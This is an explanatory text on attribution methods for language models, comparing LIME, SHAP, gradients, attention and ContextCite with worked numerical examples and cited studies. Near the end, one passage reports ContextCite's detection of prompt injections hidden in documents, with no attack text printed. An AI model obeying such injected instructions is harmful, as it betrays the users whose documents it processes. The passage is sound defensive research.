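where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The denominator is zero for the empty text and for the full text, so their weights are infinite and the fit has to match both exactly. For "not good", this forces the intercept to be 0.50 and the scores to add up to −0.40. The best fit within those limits again has scores of −0.45 and +0.05, but its errors fall differently. It is exact for the full text and the empty text and misses the two one-word texts by 0.35 each, whereas the equal-weight fit missed all four by 0.175.

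For a four-word review, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to copies with one word deleted, 0.125 to copies with two deleted and 0.25 to copies with three deleted. LIME's default weights for the same copies are 0.87, 0.50 and 0.14. Because Kernel SHAP weights a copy with one word left as heavily as a copy with one word missing, the term "local" fits it even less well than it fits LIME. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early paper on SHAP, reports that this choice of weights significantly affects how the scores divide non-linear effects among the features. The paper also reports that regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a random sample of feature orders, both for a decision tree that used ten features and for one that used only 3 of 100.

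Kernel SHAP removes one of LIME's arbitrary choices, because the user doesn't have to pick a bandwidth. The user still has to decide what it means for a word to be absent, and every score depends on that decision too.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare several ways of combining the slopes for eₜ, the embedding of the token at position t, into one score. The average of the slopes can be positive or negative, but their overall length cannot be negative, so it measures sensitivity without direction. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products:

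score of token t = eₜ · ∇f(x), with the gradient ∇ taken with respect to eₜ

Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding estimates how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same. But the slope often changes. If a classifier already gives a review's label a probability of 0.99, small changes to any word's embedding may hardly affect that probability, even though removing the whole word would lower it a great deal.

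Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging slopes along a path. It starts from a reference input x′, often a row of blank tokens, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x:

score of number i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

Here i indexes a single number in an embedding, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. Integrating the gradient along the path gives the total change in f, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

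We can apply both methods to "not good" if we treat each word as having a strength between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). Call the strength of "not" a and that of "good" b, and suppose that the classifier's output between these extremes is

f(a, b) = 0.50 − 0.10a + 0.40b − 0.70ab

This matches all four known probabilities. The slope for "not" is −0.10 − 0.70b, and the slope for "good" is 0.40 − 0.70a. At the full text, where a = b = 1, the slopes are −0.80 and −0.30, which are the leave-one-out scores. Their averages along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) are −0.45 and +0.05, which are the Shapley values. The same agreement holds for any number of words if the formula is linear in each word's strength, and the slopes at the halfway point, where every strength is 0.5, are then the Banzhaf values. A real neural network does not follow such a simple formula between its inputs, and an embedding halfway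 between "good" and a blank does not represent any word, so in practice the slopes differ from these scores.

### Why "good" changes sign

| Method | What the score answers | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How much does the full text's probability owe to this word, given all the others? | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Gradient times input | How fast does the probability change as the word begins to fade from the full text? | −0.80 | −0.30 |
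| Shapley value | How much does adding the word change the probability, on average over all orders? | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | How much does the word contribute as all words fade in together? | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| LIME with equal weights | What is the word's weight in the additive formula that best fits all combinations? | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Attention weight | What share of a token's new representation comes from this word? | between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 |

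The gradient rows assume the simple formula above.

Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of −0.30 because it measures the word's effect only in the text as written, where "not" is present. The Shapley value averages this with the +0.40 that "good" adds when "not" is absent, which gives +0.05. Both scores are correct, but they suit different purposes. A writer who wants to know what will happen if she deletes "good" needs the leave-one-out score, and the Shapley value would mislead her about the direction of the change. Someone who wants to divide the total change of −0.40 between the two words needs the Shapley values, because the leave-one-out scores of −0.80 for "not" and −0.30 for "good" add up to −1.10. A table listing the separate effects of "not" (−0.10) and "good" (+0.40) and their interaction (−0.70) would serve both purposes, but the number of possible interactions doubles with every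 extra word.

### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert and colleagues show that 26 published methods, including LIME and SHAP, follow one scheme and differ in only three choices: how to remove a part of the input, which behaviour of the model to study, and how to summarize the results. The choices are independent, and the researchers recombined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

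A removal operator can delete a word, replace it with a blank or average over several replacements. If the classifier gives "very good" a probability of 0.95, replacing "not" with "very" instead of deleting it changes the leave-one-out score of "not" from −0.80 to −0.85. If "not bad" gets 0.65, replacing "good" with "bad" changes the score of "good" from −0.30 to −0.55. SHAP averages over replacements in one of two ways. The marginal version draws them from the data without regard to the rest of the input, which can produce nonsense such as "not Tuesday". The conditional version draws only replacements that are likely given the remaining words. Covert and colleagues argue that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. But it requires a good model of which words go together, and the scores then reflect that model as well as the classifier.

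Most methods score a word by its effect on the prediction, but others score it by its effect on the model's error, meaning whether it made the prediction more or less correct. Suppose "not good" comes from a review that really is negative. The word "not" lowers the probability of "positive", which improves the prediction. Its score is therefore negative if the method measures the effect on that probability, and positive if it measures the reduction in error.

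The model's outputs on every possible set of words are too many to read, so leave-one-out, LIME's additive formula and the Shapley value each condense them into one number per word. The three methods need very different amounts of computation. Leave-one-out needs one deletion per word, while exact Shapley values require all 2^d sets for a text of d words, so for longer texts they have to be estimated from a sample.

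This scheme helps us find out why two methods give different scores. If LIME deletes words and Kernel SHAP replaces them with blanks, the difference may come entirely from the removal operator, which we can test by running both methods with the same operator. The scheme doesn't cover attention weights, because computing them removes nothing, or gradients, because they involve only tiny changes.

### How often methods disagree in practice

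In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 said they often found that the methods disagreed. Because 24 thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared, they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

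The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. Four of them compare the top k features of two explanations:

- Feature agreement: the share of the top k that the two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement: the share that also has the same position in both lists.
- Sign agreement: the share that has the same sign in both.
- Signed rank agreement: the share that has the same position and the same sign.

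The other two measures compare how two explanations order a chosen set of features. Rank correlation compares the whole order, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The text model was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in sequence, trained to sort news into four topics. For 7,600 test sentences, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.2 to 0.4.

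The figures below 0.1 overstate the disagreement between methods, because they count a word only if both methods give it the same rank. Two random rankings of 44 words would give the same rank to only about 2% of the top 11 words, though they would share a quarter of those words. The rank correlations measure agreement better, and they show that the methods agree somewhat, but not enough for one to replace another.

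In tabular data on 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, agreement between methods depended on their formulas. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Only the methods in the second pair multiply slopes by the size of the input. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored the same patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. A large part of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the methods measure and how finely they divide the input. The study did not separate these differences from error, which would have required a known correct answer.

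In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about the defendants. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they were asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared and gradient times input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well its explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness, and would lead people to reject a correct explanation of a model with a strange defect. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements at work. That figure comes from only 14 people, two of whom proposed measuring fidelity.

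*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but it does not help explain an existing model. Two methods that agree can also both be wrong about what the user wants to know.

### An impossibility theorem

Completeness can hinder a user who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a precise version of this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*.

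The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and the marginal version of SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. The theorem requires inputs that can vary continuously and a moderately rich class of possible models, and neural networks easily meet the second condition. In the worst case, using such scores to infer a model's behaviour near an input is no better than random guessing, even when the question is only whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly.

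A model with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature's reference value is 0, its actual value is 1, and the model's output is 0.2 at the reference and 0.6 at the actual value. Completeness forces the score to be +0.4, however the output changes in between. One model's output might rise steadily and still be rising at 1. Another's might climb to 0.8 halfway, then fall to 0.6 and still be falling at 1. If the feature now increases a little, the first model's output goes up and the second's goes down, yet their scores are identical, so reading +0.4 as "rising" would be wrong for the second model. With more features, the same thing happens for SHAP and integrated gradients in any model that adds up one such curve per feature.

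According to Bilodeau and colleagues, their theorem means that complete and linear methods can fail at three common tasks: describing a model's behaviour around an input, finding features that it should not be using, and advising people on how to change a decision about them. The theorem gives no estimate of how often this happens, and the problem would not arise in a network whose output changes almost in a straight line between the reference and the input. LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient fall outside the theorem because they are not complete, but this doesn't show that they succeed where SHAP fails. The theorem also does not apply directly to words that are either present or absent, but a similar problem occurs in "not good", where the score of +0.05 for "good" is correct as a Shapley value but has the wrong sign for the effect of deleting the word.

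Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first define the task concretely. Evaluating the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs can then outperform many more complicated attribution methods. For example, someone who wants to know whether a higher income would change a loan decision can enter several higher incomes and check the decisions.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one score per feature fails even for very simple functions in which a single group of features is correlated, and that scores for groups of features can succeed. For "not good", a group score would be −0.40 for the whole phrase, which is accurate but doesn't show what each word does. Someone also has to find the right groups, and a long text has a great many possible ones.

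### The dispute over attention

In the classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, the attention weight of the token at position t is

αₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √m) / Σ exp(q · kₛ / √m), summed over all positions s

Here q is the query, a list of numbers belonging to the token that collects the information. Each other token has a list kₜ, called its key, and m is the length of these lists. A close match between query and key gives a high weight. All weights are positive and add up to 1, so they cannot show whether a word counted for or against the prediction.

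Lopardo and colleagues also review the debate that began in 2019, when Jain and Wallace tested whether attention explains predictions. They argued that if it does, the weights should correlate with gradient and leave-one-out scores, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held in their experiments on several language tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the second test altered the weights of a finished model without changing anything else, and that such weights might never arise in training. They instead trained whole models to use different attention, and concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. Sun and Marasović later found that alternative weights of this kind perform poorly, which suggests that the original weights had captured something useful.

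The first test is also flawed, because disagreement with leave-one-out or Shapley values can't prove that attention is wrong. The two methods can differ in sign when both are correct, as they do for "good". Neely and colleagues similarly argued in 2021 that agreement between methods should not count as a test unless the right answer is known.

Lopardo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by working out the scores mathematically for a small transformer with a single layer. In this model, each token has a value vₜ, a list of numbers that carries its content, and the final layer multiplies it by a list of weights W. For a single attention head (one of the sets of attention weights), the output is

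f(x) = Σ αₜ · (W · vₜ), summed over all positions t

A token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by W · vₜ. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a W · vₜ of −2 contributes −1.2, while one with the same weight and a W · vₜ of 0 contributes nothing. Scoring tokens by attention alone leaves out the sign, which W · vₜ determines, and gives the second token the same high score as the first.

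LIME's score for a word that occurs once is approximately

1.5 · [ αₜ (W · vₜ) − αₕ (W · vₕ) ]

where αₕ and vₕ belong to the placeholder that replaces the word. LIME therefore compares what the word contributes with what the placeholder would contribute in the same position. If the two are equal, the score is close to zero, so the choice of placeholder matters. The gradient contains the same leading product of attention, value and final layer, plus a term for how a change in the token would shift the attention weights themselves.

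The formula for LIME assumes a long text in which no word repeats, but its scores closely matched those from five runs of the default software on a negative review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. In another example, all the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. "Popular" had the highest attention score.

This is good evidence against using raw attention weights as scores for words, because the missing factors are visible in the model's own formula. It is weaker evidence for LIME or gradients on large models, because Lopardo and colleagues warn that their analysis may not carry over to networks with many layers, where approximation errors can build up. More layers do not make attention easier to interpret, however, since each layer mixes the tokens again before the next set of weights applies. Attention can still be informative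 about other questions. Lopardo and colleagues cite work in which BERT's attention gave reliable explanations for grammatical tasks such as identifying parts of speech, where the relation between two words is itself what the user wants to know.

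## Applying the methods to a model that writes text

To explain a paragraph written by an LLM, a user has to choose which number represents the paragraph, which parts of the prompt to score, what to put in place of a removed part, and how many times to run the model. LIME's first users could mostly leave these choices to the software.

### The probability of a fixed answer

The most common target score is the probability that the model would write the same answer again. The model first answers the full prompt. The method then changes the prompt, gives the model the original answer one token at a time, and records each token's probability without generating new text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this procedure even for randomly sampled answers, in which case it explains the most frequent response in 500 runs.

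For a prompt x and an answer y, the target score is

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens t of the answer

If a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.80 and then "Darwin" 0.95, the probability of the full name is their product, 0.76. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which is useful because long answers have tiny probabilities. A 200-token answer has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ if each token has a probability of 0.9.

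Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe this target score in Captum, a software library from Meta that offers LIME, Kernel SHAP and several other methods. Their example prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and the answer is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They estimated Shapley values for five parts of the prompt:

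| Part of the prompt | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

On a natural logarithmic scale, +1.08 means that the city multiplies the probability of golf by almost 3. Miglani and colleagues point out that the male name and pronoun count towards golf and against cooking, which may reflect a bias. The choice of target also matters. The log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the scores for the three hobbies can be added together, and for Palm Coast they total −0.07. A single score for all three would make the city look irrelevant, although the city makes golf much more likely and hiking much less likely.

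*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens, which makes long and short answers easier to compare. But averaging can make an important change look small. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of one key date from 0.90 to 0.09 and leaves the probabilities of the other 99 tokens unchanged, the average log probability falls by only 0.023. It's safer to score only the part of the answer that the user cares about.

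The probability of a fixed answer does not show what the model would have written instead. Suppose a prompt includes a sentence giving a bridge's opening year as 1932, and removing that sentence lowers the probability of the answer "1932" from 0.90 to 0.05. The model might now write "1936", or that the date is unknown, or "It opened in 1932", which is the same answer in other words. The score is the same in all three cases. Captum accepts any target text, so a user who suspects a particular alternative can score it separately. A user with no alternative in mind has to let the model write a new answer.

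### The similarity between two answers

In the other common approach, the model answers the changed prompt, and a second program measures how similar the new answer is to the original. This works with any service that returns text, even one that provides no probabilities.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns an answer into a number. Their framework, MExGen, offers the log probability and several alternatives that need only the text of the answers. One compares an embedding of the whole original answer with an embedding of the whole new one. Another, BERTScore, compares the two answers using the language model BERT. A third uses a separate language model to compute how probable the original answer is, given the new one, and a fourth uses a model trained to predict whether one text implies another.

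*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses a simpler measure, the cosine similarity between the two answers' TF-IDF vectors, which reflects how much their wording overlaps. This can be a poor guide to meaning. With equal weights for all words, "The drug is safe" has a similarity of 0.89 to "The drug is not safe" but 0 to "This medicine carries no risk", because they share no words. A token that reverses the answer could therefore get a lower score than one that only changes its wording. Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they can also give a high similarity to answers that differ only in a date or a "not".

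Similarity also misses changes in the model's probabilities that do not alter its text. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.95 to 0.55, a model that always writes the most likely token still writes "1932", and the sentence scores zero. With random sampling, two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, so a sentence can get a nonzero score even if removing it does not change the probabilities.

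Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested text-only scalarizers on summarization and question answering, and found that some gave explanations close to those from log probabilities, depending on the model and task. This is encouraging for users without access to probabilities. But the largest of the three models had only 20 billion parameters, and the tasks kept the answers close to a given text, while open-ended answers can change in many more ways.

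### Choosing the parts and their replacements

Single tokens are often poor units for attribution. Miglani and colleagues note that a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and that replacing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city would usually produce a city that does not exist. Captum therefore lets users treat any word, phrase or sentence as one unit, and group related units, such as a city and its state. Each group gets one score, so users cannot separate the effects of its members.

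They also have to choose a removal operator. In the example code for this prompt, Captum replaces "Dave" with "Sarah", "Palm Coast" with "Seattle", "FL" with "WA", "lawyer" with "doctor" and "His" with "Her". The new prompt is still ordinary English, but the score measures something narrower, such as how living in Palm Coast rather than Seattle affects the answer. Replacing Palm Coast with another Florida golf resort might give a score near zero. Captum can also draw replacements from a list, so the result depends less on one comparison.

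Deleting whole sentences avoids choosing a replacement and usually leaves grammatical text, but it can change what the remaining sentences mean. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that says John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John instead, so the score for the deleted sentence includes the effect of adding a false statement as well as removing a true one.

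Larger units take fewer queries to score and are easier to read, but their scores locate the important information less precisely. MExGen scores sentences first, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words. At ten queries per unit, scoring every word in a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each would take 8,000 queries, while scoring the 40 sentences takes 400. If the user then splits two sentences into words and keeps the other 38 whole, scoring the resulting 78 units takes another 780 queries.

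Monteiro Paes and colleagues give ten queries per unit as an example for C-LIME, their version of LIME. C-LIME limits how many units can be missing at once, which keeps the copies close to the original. Their second method, L-SHAP, estimates a local version of the Shapley value by removing only units near the one it is scoring. Both methods save queries by testing few combinations, so they can miss information that occurs twice. If the second and thirtieth sentences both contain the bridge's opening date, L-SHAP with a small neighbourhood never removes them together and may score both near zero.

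In the researchers' automated tests, MExGen's methods ranked the parts of the input that mattered most to the output at the top more often than either Captum's version of LIME or PartitionSHAP, a method from the SHAP library that scores clusters of tokens. The researchers allowed both at least as many queries as MExGen's methods and had Captum's LIME score the same units of text, so MExGen's advantage over Captum cannot come from a finer division of the text or more queries.

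### ContextCite: LIME for sentences in a prompt

ContextCite is the closest descendant of LIME for LLMs. It explains an answer that a model wrote from a supplied text, called the context, such as a Wikipedia article or a set of search results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues usually score its sentences, as follows:

1. The model answers a question using the full context.
2. The software makes n copies of the context and keeps each sentence in each copy with a probability of one half.
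3. For each copy, the model computes the probability of the original answer.
4. The software converts the probabilities to log-odds and fits a linear formula with Lasso.
5. The remaining weights are the scores.

If v is a list of ones and zeros that shows which sentences a copy keeps, and f(v) is the probability of the original answer with that copy, the formula has to predict

g(v) = ln( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) )

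A linear formula can predict impossible probabilities, such as 1.2 or −0.1. Predicting log-odds avoids this because log-odds can take any value. A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50, and each increase of 0.69 doubles the odds.

The user can also attribute a single statement from the answer. The target is then the probability of that statement, given the context, the question and everything the model wrote before it. The same copies can be used for every statement, so each additional attribution takes very little extra computation.

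ContextCite differs from LIME mainly in having no proximity weight, so a copy of the context with 60 sentences missing counts as much as one with 40 missing. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability one half. A context of 98 sentences therefore usually loses between 39 and 59 of them, and the sample practically never includes a copy missing only one or two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the result a global surrogate. It describes how the answer's probability behaves when about half the context is missing, and it predicts the effect of deleting a single sentence only if the sentences' effects are nearly additive.

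### A context of two sentences

Suppose the context has only two sentences, A and B. The third column gives the probability of the original answer for each combination, and the fourth gives its log-odds.

| Context | Sentences present (A, B) | Probability | Log-odds | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 1) | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| A alone | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 1.99 | 1.86 |
| B alone | (0, 1) | 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.33 |
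| neither | (0, 0) | 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.81 |

With equal weights and no penalty, each score is again the average with the sentence minus the average without it:

- A: (2.20 + 1.99)/2 − (−2.20 − 2.94)/2 = 4.67
- B: (2.20 − 2.20)/2 − (1.99 − 2.94)/2 = 0.48

The fit misses each point by only 0.14, so the additive formula describes this case well. A multiplies the odds of the answer by about 106, and B multiplies them by about 1.6. Lasso would shrink both scores, and a strong enough penalty would remove B first.

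The comparison between A and B depends on the scale. On the probability scale, the scores would be 0.815 for A and 0.035 for B, a ratio of 23 to 1 instead of the log-odds ratio of about 10 to 1. B scores relatively higher on the log-odds scale because going from 0.05 to 0.10 roughly doubles the odds, although it adds only 0.05 to the probability. The table shows more directly whether the answer would survive without B. When A is present, removing B lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, so B matters little there.

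The additive formula works less well when two sentences say the same thing. If either one alone gives the answer a probability of 0.90 and the empty context gives 0.05, leave-one-out again scores both zero. The linear fit gives each 2.57, which at least shows that they matter, but it predicts a probability of 0.71 for one sentence alone instead of the true 0.90.

More repetition makes this worse. If a fact occurs in five sentences, only one copy in 32, on average, lacks all five. With 32 copies, there is a 36% chance that every copy keeps at least one of those sentences, and the copies would then provide no evidence that the fact matters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suspect that linearity fails when many sources contain the same information. They recommend leaving some copies out of the fit and checking whether the scores predict the model's results on them.

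### Ninety-eight sentences and 32 copies

In one example, ContextCite uses 32 copies of a 98-sentence context to explain a model's answer to a question about the weather in Antarctica. That is far too few copies for an ordinary regression, but Lasso can still produce useful scores if only a few sentences matter. In this example two did, and the effect of removing both was nearly equal to the sum of their separate effects.

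The number of copies needed grows in proportion to k · log(d), where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that affect the answer. Going from 98 sentences to 872, the longest context in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' data, raises log(d) by less than half. This advantage disappears if an answer draws on many sentences, as a summary of a whole report might, because k is then large. Scores for single words are also harder to estimate. Predictions were less accurate in their word-level test than for sentences, perhaps because answers depend on more words and words depend more on each other.

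For 98 sentences, the methods need very different numbers of queries:

| Method | Queries |
|---|---|
| ContextCite | 32 |
| Leave-one-out | 99 |
| C-LIME at ten queries per unit | 980 |
| LIME with its default setting | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 3 × 10²⁹ |

With 32 copies, an explanation takes about 32 times as much computation as the original answer, though the model can process all the copies at the same time. Methods that compare new answers take longer, because the model has to write each new answer one token at a time, whereas it can compute the probabilities of all tokens of a known answer in one pass.

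### How well ContextCite predicts removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the log probability of the original answer when the k highest-scoring sentences are missing. It tests only the top of the list. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list on new random copies v₁, …, vₘ:

LDS = ρ( [f(v₁), …, f(vₘ)], [s(v₁), …, s(vₘ)] )

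Here s(v) is the sum of the scores of the sentences kept in copy v, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the sums and the true probabilities rank the copies in the same order.

In the two-sentence example, the sums are 5.14 for A and B together, 4.67 for A alone, 0.48 for B alone and 0 for neither. The probabilities have the same order, so the LDS is 1. It would also be 1 if the scores were 2 for A and 1 for B, which would greatly overstate B's effect relative to A's. A high LDS therefore supports statements about which removals matter more, but not about how much more they matter.

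The evaluation of ContextCite used two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, the model answers a question using a Wikipedia article, which has 166 sentences on average. In Hotpot QA, it must combine information from several short documents, and in CNN DailyMail, it summarizes news articles. The comparison methods were leave-one-out, attention weights, the size of the gradient, and the similarity between each sentence and the generated statement.

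With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat all four on both measures, and more copies improved it further. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did better in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. Fitting the formula with Kernel SHAP's weights instead of equal weights gave worse results, especially with few copies. ContextCite cannot beat leave-one-out at finding the single most important sentence, because that is what leave-one-out measures. Its advantages are that it is better at finding important sets of sentences and needs less computation.

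Both measures use the same kind of deletion that produced the scores. They are good tests of whether ContextCite predicts the effects of deletions, as it was built to do, but they provide little evidence about whether removing text another way would identify the same sentences.

The size of a score is also hard to interpret on its own. In randomly chosen examples with Llama-3-8B, the highest score for any sentence was 34.3 for one statement in a news summary, 1.82 for an answer about a musician, and 0.04 for an answer about an Australian politician's party. Long statements can get large scores because their log probability adds up over many tokens. In the last example, no single sentence had much effect, either because the article repeats the information or because the model had already learned it in training.

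### When the model already has the information

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sentences that led the model to its answer, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sentences that support the answer. ContextCite is designed for contributive attribution. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false as a result, that sentence should score highly even though it doesn't support the answer. If the model would give the right answer without the context, a supporting sentence should score near zero.

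In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) examined the second case with ContextCite and three other methods. They trained models further on a set of cybersecurity documents and compared how each method ranked the parts of a context before and after. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical and two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33. The measure gives most weight to the top places.

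They conclude that the methods are unfaithful, since a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has learned its content. That is reasonable if the scores serve as citations. But if they measure what the output depends on, the change may be correct, because a model that has learned a fact no longer needs the passage. In practice, someone might delete a low-scoring passage as irrelevant when it is the only evidence a reader could check. Trinh and colleagues point out that neither LDS nor the log-probability drop would reveal this mistake, since both also measure the effect of removing text.

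### Three uses of the scores

ContextCite's first application is checking answers. Llama-3-8B answered 1,000 questions from Hotpot QA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then gave the same model only the highest-scoring sentences (for Hotpot QA, the documents that contained them) and asked whether they supported the answer. The model's probability of "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when the model was given the whole context. Each attribution used 256 copies, so this check takes a lot of computation.

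In the second, the model answers again with a shortened context. On the same two datasets, keeping only the material around the top 2 to 16 sentences for Hotpot QA, or the top 8 to 128 for Natural Questions, raised the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The researchers suggest that the model sometimes finds the right sentences but misreads them because of distracting text, and that shortening the context helps with that error. It doesn't help when the model relied on the wrong sentences, because the method selects the sentences behind the first answer even if that answer was wrong.

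The third application is finding prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document so that a model will follow them. A successful injection strongly affects the answer, so it should get a high score. The researchers tested three sets of successful attacks:

| Model | Attack | Cases | Injection ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
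| Phi-3-mini | found by optimization | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | found by optimization | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The summary figure of more than 95% is close to the average over all 133 cases, most of which are the Llama attacks. The results for Phi-3-mini are weaker and come from very small sets. One missed injection only made the model add a false reference to an otherwise normal answer.

These figures are detection rates for successful attacks, so they do not measure how often the method raises false alarms. Every context has a highest-scoring sentence, whether or not it contains an attack, so a person still has to read what the method flags. In one case, ContextCite ranked a sentence about a man who set himself on fire above the injected text. Phi-3-mini refused to summarize that article even without the injection, so ContextCite probably identified the cause of the refusal correctly,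 even though it did not rank the attack first.

### Random answers and Shapley values

The Shapley guarantees in the previous section assume that the same input always gives the same target score. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows what happens when an LLM chooses its tokens at random and the target score is the similarity between answers.

Take a prompt with two symptoms, fever and cough, and let h be the similarity between the answer to a partial prompt and the answer to the full one. The Shapley values are

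- fever: ½ [h(fever) − h(none)] + ½ [h(both) − h(cough)]
- cough: ½ [h(cough) − h(none)] + ½ [h(both) − h(fever)]

In the sum of the two scores, h(fever) and h(cough) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so each cancels if it has the same value both times. The scores then add up to h(both) − h(none), as efficiency requires. But if the software queries the model twice for h(fever) and gets similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, the total is off by half the difference, or 0.10.

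Naudot and colleagues show that symmetry and the dummy property still hold conditional on the measurements. For symmetry, this means that two symptoms get equal scores if they produce equal measurements in every combination. This will rarely happen when the model's answers are random, so two symptoms that affect the model in the same way can still get different scores.

Storing the first answer to each combination and reusing it restores efficiency and reduces the number of queries for n parts from about n · 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten symptoms. Another run with new answers would still give different scores, although each set would add up perfectly. Naudot and colleagues warn that this can make the model seem more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers for each combination reduces the noise but does not guarantee efficiency if the software draws new answers each time.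 Storing those averages would reduce the noise and guarantee efficiency, but it would take several times as many queries.

They also tested a method that needs less computation, which calculates Shapley values inside a window of three neighbouring symptoms while keeping all others in the prompt. With ten symptoms, it needs about 64 combinations. On prompts asking gpt-4.1-mini for a diagnosis, the stored-answer version stayed closest to the standard calculation, leave-one-out varied most with the number of symptoms, and the window method fell in between. The standard calculation was itself random, so close agreement with it is a useful comparison but does not prove that a method is accurate.

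TokenSHAP scores a token by the average similarity of the combinations that include it minus the average of those that do not. When the sample contains every combination, this is essentially the Banzhaf value from the previous section, before a final rescaling, and not the Shapley value that the name suggests. With the smallest sample, in which each combination lacks one token, it ranks the tokens exactly as leave-one-out would. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested it by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones, compared with 0.017 for a method that assigned scores at random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so the 0.017 suggests that much of TokenSHAP's lead could be noise.

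### Answers that depend on earlier parts of the answer

Scoring one statement at a time can miss the statement's source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The year of birth comes from the context. When the method scores the second sentence, it includes the first in the model's input, so the model can work out the age even without the context. The context sentence that gives the birth year then scores near zero, although the age came from it.

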